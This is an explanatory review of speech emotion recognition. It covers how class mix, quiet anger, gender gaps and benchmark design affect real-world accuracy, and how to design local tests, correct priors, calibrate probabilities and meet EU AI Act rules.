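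The effect of language is easier to study because two large podcast collections have nearly the same design. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) explains that BIIC-Podcast, in Taiwanese Mandarin, follows the same annotation protocol as the English MSP-Podcast. Both contain spontaneous speech with the same emotion labels and rating scales. If a system does worse after moving from one to the other, language and culture are more likely causes than in a comparison of, say, German actors with English podcasts. *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses the same pair, limited to neutral, happy, angry and sad speech.

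Emotion isn't always harder to recognize in languages other than English. In VoxEmo, Qwen2-Audio did better on the Mandarin podcasts (41.0%) than on the English ones (29.2%) after fine-tuning on each. However, this compares two systems that were each fine-tuned on the kind of speech they were tested on, so it doesn't show how well a system trained on English would work on Mandarin. Languages with little training data are a greater concern. The Urdu dataset in VoxEmo has 400 utterances, and fine-tuning on it made Qwen2-Audio slightly worse.

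### Have pretrained models closed the gap?

Some researchers expect the problem to shrink as encoders improve and datasets of natural speech grow. The best macro-F1 on podcasts rose from 35.7% in the 2024 challenge to 43.2% in 2025. The two tests were similar, but the first had 2,347 clips and the second 3,200, so better systems may not account for all of the 7.5-point gain.

Large speech models have also helped on television dialogue. Qwen2-Audio beat the EmoBox reference by 6.3 points on MELD and by 4.4 on M3ED, a Mandarin television dataset. The gains are worthwhile because the earlier systems had a macro-F1 below 34% on both datasets.

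However, the same advances have raised scores on acted speech by at least as much. Qwen2-Audio beat the EmoBox reference by 9.3 points on IEMOCAP and by 14.5 on CREMA-D. Shi and colleagues' full system beat their best simple model in macro-F1 by 8.0 points on IEMOCAP and 7.4 on podcasts, so the gap between the two datasets hardly changed.

More data alone doesn't seem to be enough either. VoxEmo's version of MSP-Podcast has 38 times as many utterances as the IEMOCAP four-class subset, but the fine-tuned model still scored below 40% on it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that something other than the amount of data makes naturalistic speech difficult. One likely cause is disagreement between listeners, which a better encoder can't remove. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues gained more by accounting for this disagreement. When they replaced the raters' vote shares with single labels in training,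 the average macro-F1 of four of their models fell from 42.1% to 38.9%.

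## Why can one emotion fail in use while the average holds up?

Anger is rare in most everyday speech, so a system can recognise it as well as it did on IEMOCAP and still give anger alerts that are mostly wrong. Unweighted accuracy (UA) stays the same because it is the average of each emotion's recall. Recall can also fall for one emotion but not others. Anger outside a studio is often quieter, some emotions have no label in the system, and some groups of speakers differ from the people in the training data.

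### The same recalls on a new class mix

The table describes an invented system and an invented service in which most speech is neutral. The recalls are the same in both settings.

| Emotion | Recall | Share in IEMOCAP | Share in the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64% | 30.9% | 85% |
| Happy | 68% | 29.6% | 8% |
| Sad | 76% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Angry | 76% | 19.9% | 3% |

UA is 71% in both settings because it ignores the shares. Weighted accuracy (WA) multiplies each recall by its share:

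- IEMOCAP: 0.309 × 64 + 0.296 × 68 + 0.196 × 76 + 0.199 × 76 = 69.9%
- Service: 0.85 × 64 + 0.08 × 68 + 0.04 × 76 + 0.03 × 76 = 65.2%

A program that labels everything "neutral" would have a WA of 85% in the service, 20 points higher than the system's, without detecting any emotion.

WA falls here only because neutral is the system's weakest class. Suppose a second system recognises 76% of both neutral and happy speech, 68% of sad speech and 64% of angry speech. Its UA is also 71%, but its WA rises from 72.0% on IEMOCAP to 75.3% in the service, even though it misses 36% of angry speech, compared with 24% for the first system.

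The invented mix is plausible. *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* puts the share of emotional speech at about 10% in banking calls and 30% in emergency calls. The mix also depends on who is speaking. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* reports that callers in the French emergency calls expressed fear, anger and sadness, while the centre's agents were more often neutral or positive.

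A change in the mix of emotions can move WA much more when recall is uneven across emotions. Uniyal and Abrol's best system labelled 66.3% of the podcast development clips correctly, but only 37.9% of the clips in the challenge's secret test. Neutral, happy and angry speech made up 78% of the development clips and 37.5% of the test clips. A system with a recall of 80% for those three emotions and 15% for the other five would score 65% on the first set and 39% on the second, so the change in mix alone could explain nearly all of the drop. Uniyal and Abrol also chose their settings using the development clips, which may account for some of it.

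### How often is an anger alert right?

Someone who receives an alert needs to know its precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends on recall, on prevalence (the share of all utterances that are angry) and on the false-alarm rate (the share of other utterances that the system wrongly labels "angry"):

- Precision = recall × prevalence ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

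The next table applies this to 10,000 utterances, with a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 6% throughout.

| Prevalence of anger | Angry utterances | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% (IEMOCAP) | 1,990 | 1,512 | 481 | 76% | 76% |
| 3% | 300 | 228 | 582 | 28% | 41% |
| 1% | 100 | 76 | 594 | 11% | 20% |

The system detects the same share of angry utterances in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer angry utterances to detect and more non-angry ones that can trigger false alarms. Keeping precision at 76% when only 3% of utterances are angry would require lowering the false-alarm rate from 6% to about 0.7%.

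A precision of 28% can still be useful to a supervisor who listens to the 810 flagged utterances, because anger will turn up about nine times as often as in a random sample. But if the software acts on each alert automatically, for instance by noting on a customer's record that they were angry, almost three-quarters of those notes will be wrong.

The false-alarm rate also changes with the class mix, because it is an average over all the speech that isn't angry. Here are two invented systems that have the same recall and false-alarm rate for anger on IEMOCAP:

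| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral speech labelled "angry" | 3% | 10% |
| Happy speech labelled "angry" | 11% | 3.5% |
| Sad speech labelled "angry" | 3% | 3.5% |
| False-alarm rate on IEMOCAP | 6% | 6% |
| False-alarm rate in the service | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| Precision in the service | 39% | 20% |

System A mostly mistakes happiness for anger, which matters little in a service where few people sound happy. System B mistakes neutral speech for anger, which matters more because most speech in the service is neutral. A reader can tell the two systems apart only if the paper includes the confusion matrix.

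### Quiet anger

The calculations so far assume that anger in the service sounds like anger in IEMOCAP. But in the emergency calls, patients were mostly annoyed or impatient. The annotators' anger category covered annoyance and impatience as well as "hot" and "cold" anger, so one label included voices that have little in common.

People also find mild emotion harder to recognise. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, listeners correctly identified 88.3% of scripted emotions acted at high intensity but only 69.0% of those acted at low intensity. Improvised speech fell between the two. The researchers think intensity explains this better than improvisation does.

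Automatic systems have a similar weakness. For the 2024 podcast challenge, Goncalves and colleagues compared predicted arousal with listeners' ratings on a seven-point scale. The baseline system's mean squared error was 0.66 for the most excited quarter of the clips and 2.24 for the calmest quarter, or typical errors of about 0.8 and 1.5 points. The other two leading systems also had larger errors on the calmest clips. Part of the error may come from the training data, since the corpus designers had searched the podcasts for emotional segments.

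Loudness is an unreliable clue to anger outside a studio. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) examines speech recorded at different distances from the microphone, some of it shouted. Shouting affected the measured loudness most, followed by distance, and emotion had less effect than either. A system that has learned to associate loud speech with anger could therefore flag a calm person who speaks up on a bad line and miss an angry person whose phone is on the table. The IEMOCAP actors each had a microphone pointed at them, so the benchmark hardly tests for these errors.

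### Anger in real calls

*End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* directly tests how well anger recognition transfers from IEMOCAP to live callers. The researchers trained a network on either IEMOCAP's improvised scenes or the French emergency calls to tell anger from neutral speech. Guessing would give a UA of 50%.

| Training data | Test data | UA |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | IEMOCAP | 81.1% |
| Emergency calls | Emergency calls | 76.9% |
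| IEMOCAP | Emergency calls | 61.9% |

When the network was trained on calls, it scored only 4 points lower on them than on IEMOCAP. Training it on IEMOCAP instead lowered its score on the calls by another 15 points, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between the two kinds of speech. The style of anger is only part of that mismatch, because the calls were also in French and the phone line carried a narrower range of frequencies. The researchers say it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed. They also report the best run in each condition, so typical results would be somewhat lower.

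At 61.9%, the network would be of little use for anger alerts. If its recall was the same for both classes, it labelled 38% of neutral segments "angry". If 3% of segments were angry and the rest neutral, fewer than one alert in twenty would be right.

With four emotions, the same network had a UA of 63.0% on IEMOCAP and 45.6% on the calls. These scores are less comparable because the IEMOCAP set included sadness and happiness, while the call set included fear and a broad "positive" class.

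Later results on the calls show that real anger is not beyond the reach of current methods. *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* fine-tuned pretrained encoders on a balanced selection of segments and lists the recall for each emotion:

| System | Anger | Fear | Neutral | Positive | UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, smaller encoder | 70.4% | 70.5% | 74.8% | 83.2% | 74.7% |
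| Sound, larger encoder | 71.6% | 69.8% | 71.7% | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| Text, larger encoder | 61.0% | 60.7% | 73.2% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| Best combination of the two | 82.4% | 71.5% | 75.6% | 87.9% | 79.4% |

The larger sound encoder has a slightly higher UA than the smaller one, but its recall for neutral segments is 3 percentage points lower. In an emergency centre, where most speech is neutral, the larger encoder could easily produce more false alarms. Adding text raised UA by 4 points, but it raised recall by 11 points for anger and by less than 2 for fear, so a service that wants to find frightened callers would benefit much less than one might expect from the rise in UA.

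Positive speech has the highest recall in every row. The positive segments averaged 3.8 words and together used only 505 different words, so they may have been unusually alike. Recall on all the callers' speech would probably be lower, because the selection left out ambiguous segments.

### When a rare emotion collapses

Fear is the clearest example of one emotion failing when the dataset changes. Bano and colleagues trained TCL-MAP, a system that uses video, sound and text, on their film and television clips. On test clips from the same collection, its F1 was between 70% and 76% for every emotion. On MELD, its F1 was 69.6% for neutral and 4.0% for fear.

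Fear makes up 12.0% of the test clips in the first collection and 1.9% in MELD, and this difference alone would lower its F1. If precision and recall were both 71% on the first collection, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same on MELD, the formula above gives a precision of about 26% and an F1 of about 38%. The actual F1 was about a tenth of that, so the system must also have missed a larger share of the fear clips, raised false alarms more often, or both.

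An average weighted by class size can hide a system's failure on one emotion. EMOE, a system trained and tested on MELD, had a weighted F1 of 59.0%, but its F1 was 73.9% for neutral speech, 6.1% for fear and 6.4% for disgust. EMOE used pictures and words as well as sound, so its results show how one class can fail but don't predict the score of an audio-only system.

### Emotions with similar arousal

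Systems tend to confuse emotions that have similar arousal, such as fear and anger. Goncalves and colleagues found that the three best systems in the 2024 podcast challenge all often labelled contempt, disgust and fear "angry". One also labelled many surprised clips "happy", and another labelled many neutral clips "sad". A service that used such a system to detect anger would get alerts about frightened people, who may need a very different response.

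A common explanation is that arousal is easier to detect in a voice than valence. Excited speech is louder, faster and higher-pitched, whether the speaker is delighted or furious. This fits the experiment by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues described earlier, in which a system needed the voice to judge arousal but could judge valence partly from the words. It would also explain why Neumann and Vu's system labelled half of the angry improvised turns "happy".

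But arousal isn't easier in every test. In the podcast challenge, the baseline's ratings were closer to listeners' ratings on valence (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on arousal (0.57). IEMOCAP's human raters also agreed better on valence, for which Busso and colleagues report a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for arousal (the maximum is again 1). These raters could see the actors' faces and knew what had been said before, so valence may be hard to judge mainly when a listener or a system has only the tone of voice. A system that learned its valence clues from the words in its training data could lose them in a service where people talk about other things.

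### Decision thresholds from the training data

A classifier's probabilities depend on how common each emotion was in training. IEMOCAP has 1,103 angry utterances for 1,708 neutral ones, a ratio of 0.65. In the invented service, the ratio is 3 to 85, or 0.035. If the emotions sound the same in both places, the odds of anger against neutral have to be adjusted as follows:

- Odds in the service = odds from the classifier × 0.035 ÷ 0.65

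Suppose the classifier gives an utterance a 70% probability of being angry and 30% of being neutral. The odds are 2.3 to 1 in favour of anger, so it answers "angry". Multiplying these odds by 0.035 ÷ 0.65 reduces them to about 0.13 to 1, or an 11% probability of anger. In the service, an utterance with this score is far more likely to be neutral.

The developer can raise the threshold to account for this, but recall then falls. An utterance in the service is more likely to be angry than neutral only if the classifier's original probability of anger is about 95% or higher. Loud, obvious anger might reach that level, but annoyance often won't. The developer has to choose between many false alarms and many missed angry callers unless the system gets better at telling the two emotions apart.

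The opposite problem occurs when the training data are mostly neutral, as in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, where recall for happiness was only 25% after ordinary training. Changing the decision rule alone can also affect the scores. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues averaged the outputs of their 14 models, macro-F1 on their internal test was 43.9%. Replacing the average with a small final layer, trained on equal numbers of each emotion, raised it to 47.2%. Some of this gain probably came from learning how much weight to give each model, rather than from the balanced training data.

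### Speech that fits none of the labels

Frustration accounts for about a quarter of IEMOCAP's turns with an agreed label, and Busso and colleagues included it because they considered it important for applications. A four-class system has no label for frustration, so it has to give frustrated speech one of its four labels.

In an IEMOCAP example from *AURAL* (2026), a speaker stumbles through "I'm trying to be patient. I know this isn't your fault", with sighs, a tense voice and an uneven pace. The label is "frustrated", and *AURAL* rules out anger because the volume doesn't rise sharply. People who run customer helplines would want to know about such a caller.

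Measurements of how four-class systems label frustrated speech are hard to find. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they added frustrated turns, but the drop doesn't show which labels those turns received. The human raters' dissenting votes on frustrated turns give a rough idea. Of those that went to one of the four standard classes, 48% were for anger, 30% for neutral, 17% for sadness and 4% for happiness.

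If the invented system from the start of this section split the 1,849 frustrated turns in the same way, it would label about 884 of them "angry", in addition to its 838 correct anger labels and 266 false alarms from the other three classes. Precision for anger would fall from 76% to 42%, but the published four-class score would not change.

Whether these extra alerts are mistakes depends on what the service is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect upset customers, alerts for frustrated turns count as correct, and about 87% of the alerts would be right. But the system would find only 58% of the angry and frustrated turns, since about half of the frustrated ones would get another label. If the service is meant to detect threats or abuse, the 884 alerts are false alarms.

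One remedy is to add a class for everything else. *Emotion recognition by fusing time synchronous and time asynchronous representations* (2020) did this on IEMOCAP, and its system recognised more than 75% of the turns in the extra class. Frustration made up 92.4% of that class, so the system had mainly learned to recognise frustration. The result doesn't show that the system could assign an emotion absent from its training data to the extra class. That class was also the largest of the five, which tends to raise its recall under ordinary training.

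Other services need labels that IEMOCAP's four-class subset doesn't have. Fear was one of the most frequent emotions among the emergency callers, and the annotators of those calls used 21 detailed labels, including pain, relief, panic and embarrassment. A longer list of emotions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The podcast challenges had eight classes, but listeners could choose frustration, annoyance and disappointment only as secondary emotions, so a system trained on the main labels can't return them.

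Some newer models accept the name of an emotion as text, so a user can ask about one that wasn't among the model's training labels. *Audio System One Model* (2026) tested such a model on podcast clips with yes-or-no questions about eight new emotions. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen clip with the emotion than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.714 for the new emotions and 0.762 for the emotions it was trained on.

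This is much better than no answer, but not enough for reliable alerts about a rare emotion. If the scores for clips with and without the emotion follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.714, a threshold that catches 76% of the clips with the emotion would also flag about 46% of the others. If 3% of clips have the emotion, about one alert in twenty would be right. Even for the trained emotions, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 38%.

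### Differences between women and men

An average over all speakers can hide a large difference between groups, and the direction of that difference can vary by emotion. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 systems, pairing each of 15 pretrained encoders and one older set of acoustic features with each of six datasets, and calculated F1 separately for women and men. The table gives the approximate difference in F1, women minus men, for the nine encoders whose results the paper breaks down by emotion.

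| Dataset | Macro-F1, all emotions | Neutral | Happiness | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | +1 to +2 points | −3 to −7 | +6 to +10 | +3 to +7 |
| MSP-Podcast | −1 to +1 | −3 | +1 to +2 | +8 to +10 |
| BIIC-Podcast, Mandarin | +1 to +3 | −25 | +29 | +1 on average |

On the Mandarin podcasts, the systems seemed to work almost equally well for women and men overall. But they recognised happiness far better in women than in men, and neutral speech far less well. The pattern was similar for every encoder, so it probably comes more from the dataset than from the encoder.

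Lin, Wu and colleagues found that gender differences in F1 tended to follow gender differences in the training data. If happy speech makes up a larger share of women's speech than of men's in a dataset, systems trained on it usually have a higher F1 for happiness in women. The correlation between the two differences ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 on the four acted datasets and from 0.22 to 0.62 on the two podcast collections. They conclude that the training mix is an important source of bias.

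That may be true, but F1 can produce such a correlation even when a system treats women and men the same. Suppose that, for both groups, a system recognises 70% of happy speech and wrongly labels 10% of other speech "happy". If 40% of the women's test utterances and 20% of the men's are happy, precision is 82% for women and 64% for men. F1 is then 76% for women and 67% for men, and the 9-point gap comes entirely from the test mix. To separate this effect from unequal recognition, we need the recall and false-alarm rate for each group.

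*CO-VADA* (2025) reports that, for systems with standard training, the gap in recall between women and men is 0.24 for sadness, 0.28 for anger, 0.29 for neutral speech and 0.38 for happiness. Unlike gaps in F1, these can't result from class mix alone, although the class mix in the training data can still affect them through the decision threshold.

No group is at a disadvantage everywhere. Women had slightly higher overall scores in *Emo-bias*, but men did better in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*. On podcasts, its system reached an average recall of at least 50% for 45.8% of female speakers and 50.4% of male speakers. On the researchers' own collection of conversations, the figures were 28.6% and 44.8%. They suspect that having more male speech in the training data contributed to the gap.

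Adding transcripts doesn't reliably narrow the performance gap between women and men. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tested speech language models in several languages and found that text often raised accuracy, but it narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others. The gap could also differ between languages for the same model, so a developer can't infer the gap in a Japanese service from an English test.

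### Age, illness and role

Measurements for each emotion by age or accent are much scarcer than those by gender. IEMOCAP has too few speakers to supply them.

*DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), a small study, found preliminary evidence that the voices of people with Alzheimer's disease change less with emotion than those of healthy speakers. Yet expert annotators heard significantly more emotion in the patients' speech than in the healthy speakers'. An earlier study that used only automatic acoustic measurements had found little difference between the groups. A system that relies on tone of voice might therefore label an upset patient "neutral" more often than a person would.

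A speaker's role in the conversation can also matter. In the French emergency calls, two annotators agreed fairly well about the callers' emotions (kappa 0.61) but much less about the agents' (kappa 0.35). The agents were trying to stay calm and in control of the call, which probably made their emotions harder to hear. Recall would also be less informative for the agents, because the labels used as correct answers are less certain.

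## What should a test show before a system is used?

A test should show how often a system recognises the emotions that matter in its intended setting, and what happens when it is wrong. A game studio that sorts recorded voice lines by mood loses little if a label is wrong, but in an emergency centre, a frightened caller whom the system labels "neutral" might wait longer for help.

### What researchers want the systems for

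In their survey, published in April 2026, Wong and colleagues compared the purposes researchers give for SER with the speech they test on. For each of the 88 papers, the team noted the stated motives, the emotions and the datasets. Three team members practised on an initial set and agreed on a list of motives. Most of the remaining papers had only one coder, so a second reader might classify some of them differently.

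The most common motive was to build machines, such as voice assistants, that respond more naturally. None of the six most used datasets came from people talking to such machines, and people tend to express emotion more subtly to a chatbot than to another person.

Sixteen papers mentioned healthcare, almost always mental health. Three used only recordings the researchers had collected themselves, and two used SUSAS, a collection of speech under simulated and real stress. The other 11 tested almost entirely on acted speech. A system for mental health care would need to detect what a patient feels, but most datasets record which emotion other people hear in the speech.

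For every motive in the survey, at least one paper used IEMOCAP. But only two of the 16 papers that tested on IEMOCAP alone mentioned entertainment, the use that most resembles its acted scenes. The emotions studied also had little connection to the papers' purposes. Screening calls was a recurring motive, yet only 3% of the papers studied frustration, while about 76% studied anger.

Wong and colleagues accept that research data need not match the final use exactly. Shared benchmarks let researchers compare results directly, which has usually sped up progress. But they worry that a good score on one kind of speech will encourage people to use the system on another. They cite an analysis by Boyd and Andalibi of patent applications for emotion recognition at work. Many of these applications treat the output as a fact about the person that can inform decisions to hire, fire or call the police.

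They suggest two ways to match the speech to the purpose. Researchers can collect suitable speech, for example by having a hidden person operate a machine that participants believe is automatic. Or they can use the speech they have for a different purpose, such as studying how television dramas portray emotion.

### What a benchmark report should contain

A benchmark score is still useful for ruling out weak systems, if the paper gives enough detail to expose the common errors.

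| What to report | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Result on the standard 5,531 utterances and ten speaker folds | A high score that comes from an easier task or split |
| Results with shared and with held-out speakers | Dependence on familiar voices |
| Result on new sentences | Memorised lines |
| Confusion matrix, in counts, for each fold | One weak emotion, or many false alarms |
| Margin of error calculated over speakers | Too much confidence in a result from a few voices |

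The first row shows the protocol that Antoniou and colleagues propose. After reporting that result, researchers can add any variant, such as improvised speech only. The EmoBox split uses sessions instead, so reporting both allows more comparisons.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu, whose audit found large losses on new speakers, recommend publishing the shared-speaker and held-out scores side by side. They also calculate retention, the held-out score divided by the shared-speaker score. On IEMOCAP, the HuBERT system of Wang and colleagues scored 79.58 with shared speakers and 73.01 with held-out speakers, a retention of 92%. A system that learned little in either condition can also have high retention, so readers need both scores. To isolate the effect of familiar voices, researchers should train both versions on the same number of utterances and make any altered copies of the recordings after splitting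 the data.

A test on new sentences needs new speakers too, which means leaving out some of the data. In Atmaja and Sasou's Japanese experiment, the split by both speaker and sentence excluded 5,200 of the 20,000 utterances because each had either a test speaker or a test sentence, but not both.

The confusion matrix should contain counts because a percentage alone doesn't show whether it is based on only a few examples. A reader can also use the counts to calculate precision for a different mix of emotions, assuming each emotion sounds the same in the new setting.

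The margin of error should reflect the number of speakers, just as an IEMOCAP margin should reflect the number of sessions. In the audit, the recurrent network correctly classified 60.0% of clips from new EMO-DB speakers. Treating the ten speakers as the sample gives a 95% margin of 9.5 points, while treating the 535 clips as the sample gives 4.2 points.

### Designing a local test

A company that wants to use a system to alert supervisors to angry customers needs to test it on the company's own calls, and should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. If supervisors can listen to only 100 clips a day, a system that produces 800 alerts a day is no use to them, whatever its accuracy.

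The test sample should come from the channel the system will use, after phone compression and automatic segmentation by the software. It should cover different hours, days and types of caller. Clean recordings divided by hand would hide some of the errors that occur in practice.

Several raters should then label each segment, hearing the same audio the system receives but not seeing its output. The categories should match the decision the system will be used for. "Annoyed enough that a supervisor should know" may be more useful than "angry". With five raters, the company could count a segment as angry if at least three choose that label, then check how much the results change if two votes are enough. Segments the raters disagree on should stay in the test, because the live system will have to process such segments too.

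Developers often need some local speech to set the alert threshold, and this should come from callers who are not in the test. The final report should give the recall and precision for each emotion that matters, the number of alerts per day and the results for relevant groups of callers. Precision must reflect how often each emotion occurs in real calls because, as the previous section showed, the share of false alerts can vary widely at the same recall.

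### How many utterances are enough?

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of utterances that truly have the emotion:

- True cases needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin²

If the company expects a recall of about 0.7 and wants to measure it to within 10 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1², or 81 angry utterances. The rarer anger is, the more utterances the company has to label to find that many.

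| Margin | Angry utterances needed | Random utterances at 3% anger | Random utterances at 1% anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
| 5 points | 323 | About 10,800 | 32,300 |

At IEMOCAP's average of 4.5 seconds, 8,100 utterances last about ten hours. Five raters would spend 50 hours just listening.

The formula assumes that utterances are independent, so it gives too small a number if many of them come from the same caller. If each angry caller contributes four angry utterances and the results for the same caller have a correlation of 0.3, the company needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.9, times as many angry utterances, which raises 81 to 154. Taking only one utterance from each call largely avoids the problem. To report separate figures for women and men, the company needs enough angry utterances from each group.

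Precision takes less labeling to measure because the raters only have to label alerts. If about 28% of alerts are correct, 310 randomly chosen alerts are enough to estimate precision within 5 percentage points, however rare anger is.

### Searching for rare emotions

The company can reduce the work by labelling more of the speech that is likely to be angry. In this invented example, it has 100,000 utterances and sorts them by the system's anger score. A high score triggers an alert.

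| Anger score | Utterances | Labelled | Angry among those labelled | Each one represents | Estimated angry utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 5 | 700 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 1,500 | 27 | 10 | 270 |
| Low | 80,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The raters labelled 3,500 utterances and found 167 angry ones, twice as many as they could expect from 8,100 random utterances. The system had flagged 140 of the 167, which suggests a recall of 84%. This is too high because the company labelled a fifth of the alerts but much smaller shares of the other utterances. Weighting each angry utterance by the number it represents gives an estimated recall of 700 ÷ 970, or 72%.

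The recall estimate depends heavily on the low-scoring group, where one angry utterance in the sample would have counted as 80 and lowered the estimate to 67%. Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 240 angry utterances in the whole group and a recall of 58%. The company therefore can't skip this group, which may contain the quiet anger that the system misses. Labelling more of it is the surest way to narrow the range. Customer complaints made after calls could also help find missed cases, but the company would have to put those calls in a separate group and weight them accordingly.

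### Correcting for a different class mix

The previous section adjusted the odds of anger against neutral speech for a service where anger is rarer than in IEMOCAP. Prior correction does this for all the emotions at once, without retraining:

1. For each emotion, divide its share in the service by its share in the training data.
2. Multiply the classifier's probability for that emotion by the result.
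3. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Here is the calculation for one utterance, with the IEMOCAP shares and the invented service from the previous section:

| Emotion | Classifier's probability | Service share ÷ training share | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 85 ÷ 30.9 = 2.75 | 0.550 | 80.3% |
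| Happy | 10% | 8 ÷ 29.6 = 0.27 | 0.027 | 3.9% |
| Sad | 5% | 4 ÷ 19.6 = 0.20 | 0.010 | 1.5% |
| Angry | 65% | 3 ÷ 19.9 = 0.15 | 0.098 | 14.3% |

The most likely label changes from "angry" to "neutral". The company may still want an alert, depending on the cost of each error:

- Alert threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an angry customer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and this utterance should trigger an alert. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the utterance should not trigger one.

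The training shares in the calculation have to match how the developers trained the system. If they weighted the loss so that all four emotions counted equally, they should use 25% for each instead of its share of the dataset.

The service shares can come from a random local sample. The company could also estimate them from the alert rate, without any local labels:

- Share of anger = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

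If a system has a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, and it flags 8.1% of utterances, the share of utterances that contain the target emotion is (8.1 − 6) ÷ (76 − 6), or 3%.

This works only if anger and the other emotions sound the same in the service as in the test that supplied the recall and false-alarm rate. If customers' anger is quieter and recall is really 50%, alerts fall to 7.3% of utterances, and the formula gives a share of 1.9% although the true share is still 3%. The company would underestimate how common anger is, and the correction would hide even more of it.

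Even with the right shares, prior correction can make results worse when the sound has changed. An annoyed customer who speaks quietly might get probabilities of 60% for neutral, 5% for happy, 15% for sad and 20% for angry. The correction lowers the 20% for angry to 1.7%, which is below even the 10% threshold.

A labelled local test can reveal this problem. If only the class mix has changed, the original system's recall for each emotion should stay about the same. A fall in recall for anger from 76% to 50% would mean that the speech is different, or that the local raters use the label differently. With 81 angry utterances, the company could detect a fall of that size, but not one from 76% to 70%.

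### Checking the probabilities

Prior correction also assumes that the original probabilities are accurate. If a system is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the utterances to which it assigns a 70% probability of anger are angry. To check this, testers group utterances with similar probabilities and count the angry ones. If the system assigned a probability of about 90% to 200 utterances and only 120 (60%) were angry, it is overconfident.

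One common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a number before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the number that makes the probabilities fit a labelled validation set best. Dividing by 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two emotions. With only two emotions, a 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or 81%.

The developers should fit the probabilities on validation data with the same mix of emotions as the training data, then apply prior correction to adjust for the local mix. Or they can fit the probabilities to a random local sample, with an adjustable offset for each emotion. These offsets already account for the local mix, so adding prior correction would count it twice.

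A well-calibrated system isn't necessarily useful. If 3% of utterances are angry, a program that gives every utterance a 3% probability of anger is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the angry ones from the rest. A system can also be well calibrated on average but not for particular groups. Suppose it gives a 40% probability of anger to equal numbers of utterances from older and younger callers, and 20% of those from older callers and 60% of those from younger callers are angry. The 40% is correct overall, but too high for older callers and too low for younger ones.

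If anger starts to sound different after a system is calibrated, the calibration is no longer valid. Recalibrating with newly labeled calls can correct the probabilities, but it can't separate angry callers from neutral ones if both now get the same scores.

### Letting the system decline to answer

A system can also abstain, which means giving no label when its probabilities are too close or too low. A person can then listen to the segment. The table divides the invented system's 10,000 utterances from the previous section, 300 of them angry, into three groups:

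| Probability of anger | Utterances | Angry utterances | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 105 | Automatic alert |
| Medium | 660 | 123 | A person listens |
| Low | 9,190 | 72 | Nothing |

The automatic alerts are right 70% of the time, compared with 28% when the system flagged all 810 utterances in the first two groups, but they include only 35% of the angry utterances. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the anger they hear, the alerts and reviewers together identify about 68% of the angry utterances.

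A test report should state how many utterances the system left unanswered and what happened to them. Skipping difficult speech raises accuracy on the utterances the system does answer, so that accuracy can be high even if the service as a whole performs poorly.

Abstention doesn't catch errors the system makes with high confidence, so nobody will review the 72 angry utterances in the last group. A four-class system may label a frustrated caller angry with high confidence, and its confidence won't necessarily drop when an emotion sounds different from the training data. The system may also abstain more often for some groups of speakers than for others, so testers should compare the rates.

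If an emotion sounds different in the service than in the original training data, developers usually need new training data from the service. Training on such data made a large difference in the experiment with French emergency calls. The company should then repeat the local test, and keep labelling a small random sample after launch in case the callers or the phone system change.

### What EU law requires

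The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of emotion recognition whatever their accuracy. The main dates, as they stand in December 2026, are:

| Date | Rule for emotion recognition |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform the people exposed to a system |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems, including declared accuracy |
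| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The ban covers both selling and using a system for this purpose, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, gives the example of call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger. One reason for the ban is the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", according to the Act's introduction, as quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

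This ban does not cover a system that analyses only customers. But a system that processes both sides of a call may also infer the employee's emotions, so a call centre would be wise to keep the employee's audio out. The ban became enforceable in August 2025. About a year after the ban first applied, authorities had not announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

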